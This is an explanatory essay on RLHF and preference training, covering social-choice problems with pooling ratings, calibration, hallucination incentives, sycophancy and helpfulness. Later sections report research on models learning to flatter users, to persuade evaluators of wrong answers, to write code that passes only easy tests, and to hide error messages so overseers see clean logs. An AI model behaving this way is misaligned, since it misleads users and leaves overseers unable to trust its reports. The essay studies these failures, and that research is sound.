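Pooling can fail even when every rater is well informed and consistent. Suppose the chatbot has three safe answers to the question about back pain. Answer A is to take paracetamol and avoid ibuprofen. Answer B is the same advice with a long explanation of the reasons and doses. Answer C is a brief explanation of the reasons, with an instruction to phone a pharmacist before taking anything.

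The first rater wants something the patient can use at once, and ranks the answers A, B, C. The second wants an explanation, and ranks them B, C, A. The third is the most cautious and doesn't like a chatbot giving doses, and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No numerical reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

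A reward model fitted to these votes still gives each answer a numerical score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain what the scores measure in the ideal case, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reward ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, which is the same ranking that the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, would produce.

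In the example, each answer beats one rival with two-thirds of the votes and loses to the other with one-third, so all three average 50% and get the same reward. The reward model then predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, though two-thirds of the raters prefer the same answer in each. It would give the same scores if none of the three raters had a preference. Equal rewards leave the starting model's probabilities unchanged under the exponential formula, so if that model gave answer A 70% of the time, it would continue to do so.

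Adding a paraphrase can also break the tie. Suppose the training data includes a second version of B, reworded but otherwise identical, and raters are split evenly between the two versions. A now wins 56% of the time against a randomly chosen rival, each version of B wins 50%, and C wins 44%. A ranks first and C last, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises naturally with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

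The example shows that people with consistent preferences can together produce a cycle, but not how often cycles occur in real preference data. Even without cycles, the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike, which can make the model's answers bland. Training can then exaggerate a narrow majority. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that start out equally likely, the exponential formula gives the preferred answer a 60% chance at beta = 1 but an 88% chance at beta = 5.

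Pooling comparisons also hides how strongly each person prefers an answer. Suppose two users slightly prefer the clear but wrong answer, by 1 point each on their own reward scales, and a third user, who takes warfarin, is worse off with it by 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these three would choose the clear answer 48.7% of the time on average. Three users who each disliked it by 0.05 points would choose it equally often. The pooled win rate therefore can't distinguish a net harm of 8 points from one of 0.15.

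*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater. The result covers models that score an answer by adding up weighted features and are fitted by the standard method or one of a wide family like it. The reversal can happen because the same weights have to apply to all comparisons. For example, every rater might prefer a particular answer with a warning to the same answer without one, but if raters usually dislike caveats, the fitted weights could penalise the warning. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, and real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights.

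### What social choice theory offers

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can combine individual preferences. Its best-known result, published by Kenneth Arrow in 1950, is that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. Developers therefore have to choose which properties to give up, and at present the loss function determines that choice. For their simplified setting, Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects unanimous preferences and also follows the majority on every pair whenever some reward function can do so.

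*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between elections and RLHF affect how the classic results of social choice theory apply. Voters in an election rank every candidate, whereas raters see a tiny fraction of possible answers and the model has to generalise to the rest.

One way to handle cycles is to choose answers at random instead of picking a single winner. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it in a majority vote on average. In the example with three raters, it gives A, B and C a third each. Adding an exact copy of B would only split B's third between the two. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. The policy plays against versions of itself and learns to produce answers that people would prefer to any opponent's, without reducing the preferences to one score per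 answer.

Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee for this method, assuming each rater's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee depends on η, which measures how reliably raters' choices follow their satisfaction. When η is large, plain reward fitting without a KL penalty in some cases achieves only about 1/η of the best possible average satisfaction. Nash learning always achieves at least about 2/η, and no method that sees a single comparison from each rater can guarantee more. With η = 10, these fractions are roughly a fifth for Nash learning and a tenth for plain reward fitting. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

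Developers can also collect more information from raters. Under fairly mild conditions, they can work out which types of rater make up the population from two comparisons per rater, but never from one. How long a rater takes to decide may indicate how strongly they feel. Developers can also train several reward models for different groups and let users choose between the resulting policies, though a chatbot fitted closely to each user could reinforce what that user already believes.

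All of these methods handle disagreement among raters, but they don't correct for what the raters don't know. If 70% of raters prefer the clear answer because they don't know that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, that answer wins under the Borda count and majority rule, and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, so better voting rules would not be enough. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences can change with context or result from an oppressive or addictive environment. A system that satisfies someone's preferences perfectly could still serve that person badly. Instead, they propose that AI systems should meet standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For a general chatbot, the standard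 would be that of a good assistant, who respects a person's values, admits when a choice is hard, and may refuse to help with harming others.

In the warfarin case, the patient may well prefer the friendly answer, but a good pharmacist would not give it. Most patients would want the chatbot to meet the same standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more to how developers describe RLHF than to how they use it. They accept that a single reward is reasonable in narrow contexts where people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also observe that raters are usually asked which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they personally like, so the labels are already evidence about a standard.

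The difference still matters in practice when raters disagree. If the labels are votes, each rater counts equally, but if they are evidence about a standard, a developer has reason to give more weight to people who know more or who would bear the harm. For judgements about harmful content, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting raters from the groups most affected, or in some cases following the person who objects most strongly. But somebody has to settle the standard first. Pharmacists may agree about ibuprofen, but developers have no comparable group to ask when a chatbot should refuse a request.

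A practical defence avoids much of this. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, concedes that the method will never fully solve the problem of human preferences, but says that in practice it deals with "more tractable problems of style and performance". The table of disagreements gives this some support. Length is the most common cause in MultiPref, and length and format are the most common in HelpSteer2. A chatbot that settles on a middling length isn't very unfair to anyone. But raters judge style and substance in a single choice, so in the warfarin case, a developer who only wanted to teach a clear style would also be rewarding bad advice.

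### The case for prohibitions

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a preprint that presents no new experiments, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. Cheng's reasoning is that no finite set of comparisons can fully specify which answers are better, because that depends on many interacting considerations, whereas an answer's faults are definite and can be checked one at a time. Each prohibition permanently rules out some answers, and after enough prohibitions, whatever remains should be acceptable.

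The warfarin case shows the appeal, because "Don't tell people on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe" is a short rule that holds whatever writing style the patient prefers. Cheng also cites a 2025 study in which penalising wrong solutions to mathematics problems, without rewarding correct ones, worked as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty moves probability to the other answers in proportion to the probability the model already gave them.

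That mechanism can also make errors that raters miss more likely. Suppose a model gives an obviously wrong answer 50% of the time, a subtly wrong one 30% of the time and a correct one 20% of the time. If raters catch only the obvious error and training eliminates it, the correct answer rises to 40%, but the subtle error rises to 60%. In mathematics, an automatic check catches both errors, so the experiment is good evidence for penalties where a checker exists but much weaker evidence about human values.

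Prohibitions are also probably less definite than Cheng claims. In MultiPref, a fifth of the disagreements involved two different ways of refusing, and safety played a part in 16%. Prohibitions can conflict, as when one rule forbids alarming patients needlessly and another forbids leaving out a serious risk. A model can also obey a rule against bad medical advice by declining every medical question. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not capture helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep positive preferences for them. With that concession, the proposal is a fairly sensible division of labour between prohibitions and preferences.

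### Written principles, rubrics and specialist raters

Written principles include the reasons for a preference in training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. A principle such as "don't understate medical risks" gives the reason the long answer is better, and outsiders can read and object to it, which they can't do with 100,000 clicks. Cheng attributes the lower rate of flattery in some Claude models to this method, but companies' models differ in too many ways for comparing them to show the cause.

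Developers who use principles still have to combine people's views. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks how they should turn diverse preferences into a representative constitution. This is the same voting problem, with principles as the candidates. Halpern and colleagues add that a person or model must still use discretion when two principles conflict.

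A rubric is more specific than a comparison because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain and gives each item points. The total is the reward. For the warfarin question, a rubric might give 3 points for recommending paracetamol, 3 for advising the patient to ring the clinic if the pain continues and 2 for being easy to read, and subtract 10 for calling ibuprofen safe. The clear answer then scores 3 + 2 − 10 = −5 and the badly organised one scores 3 + 3 = 6. These scores show that the clear answer is better written but that this doesn't make up for its error, while a comparison would have recorded only which answer won.

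The rubric's points still add up to a single score, so someone has to decide, for example, that a dangerous error counts five times as much as poor readability. The rubric also omits whatever its author didn't think of. A program can mark some of the items. Lambert describes creating preference pairs by asking a model the same question with and without a constraint, such as writing only in lower case, and preferring the answer that obeys the constraint. These pairs can work better in narrow areas like this than pairs that someone judged for overall quality.

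Most rubric items need a judge, usually another language model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to pick a clear winner even for pairs of answers that people disagree about. On one existing benchmark, the judges wrongly marked models down for refusing unsafe requests or for asking what an ambiguous request meant. A written standard therefore helps only where the judge follows it, which developers have to check against human judgements.

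Specialist raters supply knowledge that ordinary raters lack. A pharmacist would spot the ibuprofen error, but raters who don't know about it would miss it no matter how many of their judgments were pooled. The benefit should be largest for disputes that involve errors, which were 14% of the sample from MultiPref and 24% of the one from HelpSteer2. For disputes about length or layout, a specialist adds only another personal preference and costs more. Human data is already expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want.

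When a pharmacist picks the better of two answers, the choice doesn't record why, so a reward model trained on it could learn to favor long answers even if length wasn't the reason. Developers learn more from specialists who also write down what was wrong, as a critique or a rubric item. Lambert says that written critiques carry a richer signal but are harder to collect, and that developers don't often use them on a large scale. A pharmacist can judge whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but has no special authority over whether a chatbot should be answering the question.

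## Whether preference training makes models more accurate

A pharmacist can usefully judge a model's advice about ibuprofen because the advice is either right or wrong. Developers want preference training to make all of a model's factual claims more reliable, but "accurate" can mean several things. An answer is correct if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the model takes to be true, so an honest answer can be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are true. An answer can also be convincing, which means only that people believe it.

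Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. It doesn't, so a model that would otherwise have answered no but agrees with the user is neither correct nor honest, though the user may well be convinced. A model that answers "probably not" is correct, but whether it is calibrated depends on how often it is right when it says "probably".

Because raters see only the answer, they reward convincing answers directly but reward correctness, honesty and calibration only as far as they can check them. InstructGPT's mixed results on truthfulness are consistent with this, since it improved most where the prompt gave the rater the relevant text.

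### Schulman's case for rewards

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known argument that reinforcement learning should help with accuracy, in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. He started with a flaw in supervised fine-tuning. A contractor might write the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". This example teaches the model to report what it knows if it learned the fact in pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to name a film whether or not it knows one. The contractor can't tell which will happen, because nobody can see what the model knows. Examples with wrong answers can instead teach a model to withhold information.

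Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model imitates a larger one, as Stanford's Alpaca did with answers from an OpenAI model. The small model has learned fewer facts, so copying the larger model's answers trains it to guess more often.

Imitation can still teach a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake. In Schulman's view, rewards, unlike imitation, can also teach it when to do these things. The model writes its own answers, and if right answers get a higher reward than "I don't know" and wrong ones get a lower reward, it can learn to answer only when it is likely to be right. This requires some internal sign of whether it knows the answer, which Schulman thought models have for simple questions. In support, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 work by Kadavath and others that found larger models reasonably well calibrated on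 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

How confident a model must be before it guesses instead of saying "I don't know" depends on the sizes of the rewards. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer just as often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a right answer then scores 2.9 points above "I don't know" and a wrong one 2.9 points below, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the model is more than 50% confident. But if raters miss most errors, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time, a wrong answer scores only 0.4 points below "I don't know", and guessing has the higher expected reward at any confidence above 12%. If raters usually prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know" because it looks like an answer, guessing has the higher expected reward at any confidence.

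Schulman recognised most of this difficulty himself. He pointed out that a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is, that raters often lack the information to check a claim, and that a long answer may contain one error in a hundred lines of code. He said human approval measures "what's convincing, what sounds right". His argument therefore shows that a reward for being right could teach a model to express doubt, but not that a reward for approval will.

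### GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning

The evidence most often cited against preference training on accuracy comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but clearly less so after reinforcement learning.

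The exponential formula predicts something like this. Suppose a base model gives option A 60% and option B 40% on many questions, and A is right on 60% of them and B on the rest. If the reward model scores A one point higher, then at beta = 2 the probability of A rises to 92%. Training has added no information about which answer is right, so the model is now overconfident. But if it samples its answers from these probabilities, its accuracy rises from 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) to 58%, so the same training run can make a model less calibrated and more accurate.

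The loss might also matter less to users than it seems, because they read the model's words, not its probabilities. A model with distorted probabilities could still learn to write "I'm about 60% sure" at the right times. OpenAI's comparison doesn't test whether models can do this. It also covers only one model from 2023 and one kind of question, so it is weak evidence about 2026 models.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may have to lose some calibration to stop inventing things. Predicting text well requires a model's probabilities to match how often things occur. If the model systematically gave too much probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. But a calibrated text predictor has to invent things. A birthday follows no pattern,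 so a model that has never read someone's birthday can only spread its probability over the days of the year, nearly all of which are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often base models invent facts. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how many facts the sample misses. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it states. A model could avoid every such error by always writing "I don't know", but it would predict text very badly. Post-training can stop the inventions only by moving the model away from the distribution of the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

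### Grading that punishes "I don't know"

Hallucinations nevertheless persist after post-training. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such errors to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

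Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is sure of 60 answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and makes 30 false statements. If it admits that it doesn't know, it scores 60 and makes none. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will therefore pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine are scored this way. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some made-up content.

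They propose printing a confidence threshold in each test's instructions. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess made with confidence p earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so on the test of 100 questions the guessing model would score 40 and the abstaining model would still score 60. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. They want such thresholds in the tests that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others.

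This argument is about incentives. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two kinds of grading and compare them, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also isn't an argument against preference training in particular. They list RLHF, AI feedback and DPO among the methods that earlier studies found to reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many raters can recognise those errors. But when a model gives a wrong birthday, a rater who doesn't look it up sees only a confident answer next to an unhelpful one.

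Preference training can make a model more likely to answer or more likely to abstain. One of Wang and colleagues' two reward models led to more fabrication, and the other led to more unanswered questions.

### Whether raters prefer agreement to truth

In another 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman gave a general account of how approval and truth can diverge. He describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. The rater's choice stands in for the truth, the reward model for the rater, and the trained policy for the best policy under that reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states as a general rule that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, but the data on what raters choose are less one-sided.

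Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, where a model favors the user's opinion over the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, they found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Selecting the answers that a reward model scored highly sometimes produced less truthful results.

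Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, however. So in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, and rate how far each answer agreed with it on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In tests, this grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three collections of human choices. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who were asked to judge as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on two models' answers, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

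| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters favoured answers that agreed with the user, but only weakly, and hardly at all in Community Alignment. Much of the effect came from cases where the user was right. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

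The margins on false claims matter more for accuracy, and they differ across datasets. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the answer that challenged the claim. High stakes roughly doubled the overall margin in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but cut it in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see these results as evidence against the simple explanation that models learn flattery from human feedback because people like it. That seems right in general, but the 23.4-point margin is larger than any they report for valid claims, and it comes from the dataset whose raters most resemble ordinary users.

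### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the model, because training pushes on it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the ideal case described by the exponential formula, the change in how often the model agrees is

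new rate − base rate = Cov(A, exp(beta × reward)) / average of exp(beta × reward)

where Cov is the covariance and both it and the average are taken over the base model's answers. The covariance is positive if the answers that agree tend to have larger values of exp(beta × reward) than the ones that don't. Sycophancy on that prompt therefore rises exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward go together in what the base model already writes.

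Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and that agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0.5. At beta = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 2.72 and 1.65, and their weighted average is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1.65 = 1.97. When A is either 0 or 1, the covariance is the share that agrees times the share that doesn't times the gap between their exponentiated rewards, or 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.07 = 0.225. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.114, so agreement rises from 30% to about 41%. At beta = 4, the same rewards raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

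Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. With that gap, agreement would rise from 30% to 38% at beta = 1 and to 64% at beta = 4. This is only an illustration, because most of that preference may concern valid claims, but it shows that a margin that looks negligible in the data can still matter after training.

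Under the formula, the effect is small if the base model almost never agrees with the user. In the first example, a base rate of 1% rises to only 7% at beta = 4. A model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks is therefore largely protected.

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if its average reward is higher than that of correction, but under strong optimisation a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5%, which are superbly written, get 3. Corrections then average only 0.15, and at beta = 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At beta = 2, the superb corrections have enough weight to bring agreement down to 13%. If the few exceptional answers instead endorse the user's mistake eloquently, agreement can fall under weak optimisation and rise under strong optimisation.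 A developer who checks only the average rewards would miss these reversals.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreement gets a higher average reward exactly when its average log-odds of winning these comparisons is positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is slightly negative, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

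Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the false belief in the prompt themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own prompts, and the large margin on invalid moral claims there fits this conjecture, although the three datasets differ in many other ways.

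Shapira and colleagues tested how common such reward gaps are, using factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three public reward models of very different sizes. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest. Some of the gap may come from style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets of answers and didn't control for length or warmth.

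They then applied best-of-N to a separate model. On prompts where the reward favoured endorsement, sampling more answers made the model more sycophantic. On the other prompts, it made the model more truthful. Since the reward favoured correction on 60% to 70% of prompts, optimisation pushed towards the truth more often than away from it. But on the full set of prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, so the harm can outweigh the benefit, though this comparison involves only one pair of models.

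They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to return agreement to its base rate. They prove that, among policies that don't increase sycophancy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF produces. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the reward advantage of these answers and leaves agreement at 30%. They haven't trained a model this way, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N sampling.

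The proposal has two practical weaknesses. It needs a detector for answers that endorse the user's view, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse the view in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for common misconceptions but not for a user's novel argument about a tax rule, and a developer who could settle such questions automatically could reward true answers directly.

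### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training also makes wrong answers more persuasive when the user has no opinion for a sycophantic model to agree with. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

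The reading model was trained against two reward models in separate runs. One was a general model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes, and the other was fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such questions. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest of its tests, which imitates the few simple tests the students tended to write.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
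|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazier. After training, the reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student wrote.

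Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code for the reading experiment and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The policy saw a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of questions were impossible to answer from it. When they reran the training with the general reward, the resulting model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to persuade.

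Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues' model had stayed near 50%. The change of model explains part of the difference, because with Llama 3.1 and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would find the corrected model's errors easier to spot.

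*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the published version of the critique, reports a reply from Wen's team that cutting long inputs is common in practice. The team had withheld the passage deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check a long article. This fairly describes some labelling work, but the original paper presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention the missing passage. The reading results are better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check anything than of what RLHF normally does.

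The programming result has held up better. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions had text cut, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these factors explained most of the effect. The reward in that experiment did measure part of correctness, and the model learned to satisfy that part.

### Overseers who see only part of the work

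Wen's defence raises a general problem, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically. The paper assumes that a person judges behaviour from incomplete observations and fills in the rest from their own beliefs. It proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF then produces a policy that makes its work look better than it is, spends effort on making a good impression, or does both.

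In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the person sees only a log. The agent can add standard code to its command to discard error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time and the person rates successes 1 and failures 0. If the agent leaves the errors visible, its average rating is 0.5. If it discards them, the log is always clean, and a person who thinks 80% of clean logs mean success will give an average rating of 0.8. Training therefore favours the agent that hides its errors, even though the software works no more often.

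The agent gains from hiding errors only because the person holds a mistaken belief. If the person knew that half of these clean logs hide a failure, they would rate them at 0.5, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. But an agent that succeeded and left a short, clean log would also get 0.5, so it could raise its rating by filling the log with proof of success, even if this wasted time. Letting the person see the hidden error messages would fix both problems.

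### Whether the fault lies in the feedback

Defenders of preference training can reply that all of these failures come from bad feedback, and that learning from feedback works as intended. Several experiments support this. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of imitated human judgement, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues' model learned to answer correctly once the reward model was given the passage. In the exponential formula, optimisation can only amplify a bias already in the reward.

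Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from more representative groups and checking a dataset's balance before training on it, so that the bias towards agreement isn't concentrated in the cases that need correction. The near-zero margin in Community Alignment suggests that the way people collect comparisons matters. Nobody has yet shown that training on such data makes a model more accurate.

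But better labels can't remove every fault, because the reward model has to generalise from them. Suppose every rater is perfectly accurate, and 90% of the users in the dataset are right. Raters will nearly always prefer the answer that agrees with the user. A reward model can predict most of their choices by rewarding agreement, without learning to tell true claims from false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this risk.

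Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback from written rules or AI systems, which needn't share raters' biases. Such feedback can introduce its own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised each value and with paired rubrics that played it down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is small given that the values were chosen to produce it, and some randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement while others reduced it. But a well-meaning developer might easily include the 20 chosen values in a rubric.

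Information about the user in a model's input is also a more immediate cause of some sycophancy in finished products than the training data. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user right before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, more than twice the effect of the rubrics. Training may have made the models responsive to such profiles, but a developer could reduce this part of the problem by changing the input.

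Verifiable rewards go furthest in answering the objection, because flattery has no effect on a proof checker. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training on correct answers worked better than training on an AI judge's verdicts. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely from automatic checks, reliably counts the letters in a word. When Kalai and colleagues asked its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it wrongly answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. They attributed the difference to step-by-step reasoning, which the checks had rewarded only indirectly.

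An automatic check still catches only the errors it tests for. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' study was automatic, but it ran only two easy tests when the full set averaged 34, and the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests. No automatic check exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, including many medical and legal questions.

Checks that mark answers only as right or wrong also don't improve calibration. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training on them favors guessing. Schulman hoped rewards would solve this problem, but his argument needs a reward that ranks admitting ignorance above making an error, by enough that bluffing lowers the expected score. A developer can make an automatic check do this by subtracting points for wrong answers. Human raters can penalize errors only if they notice them.

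## Whether preference training makes models more helpful

Users can usually tell whether an answer was useful, even when they can't tell whether a fact in it, such as a birthday, is right. But "helpful" has at least three meanings: an answer can do what the user asked, be the one the user prefers while reading, or leave the user better off later.

Suppose a woman missed her brother's engagement party, he got angry, and she asks a chatbot to write him a message saying that he overreacted. The chatbot does what she asked if it writes that message clearly. She will probably like the answer more if it adds that anyone in her position would feel hurt. But if she was mostly in the wrong, a few sentences on how the evening looked to her brother might do her more good.

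Raters record only which answer they preferred on reading it, so preference training works directly on the second meaning of helpfulness. It also does well on the first, because people can usually see whether an answer follows an instruction. InstructGPT's large gains over GPT-3 were mostly in following instructions. There is much less evidence on the third meaning, because researchers have to find out what happened to the user afterwards.

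### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

The slogan "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from Anthropic, where Amanda Askell and others set it out in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They chose these words for being "simple and memorable" and seeming to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. They describe a helpful AI as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless the task is harmful. It might also suggest a better approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level language. This description covers the first meaning and some of the third. They expected the criteria to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help hurting someone else.

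In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected training data based on the slogan. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and saw two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what these words meant. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later searched the resulting HH-RLHF dataset and two others for a bias towards agreement.

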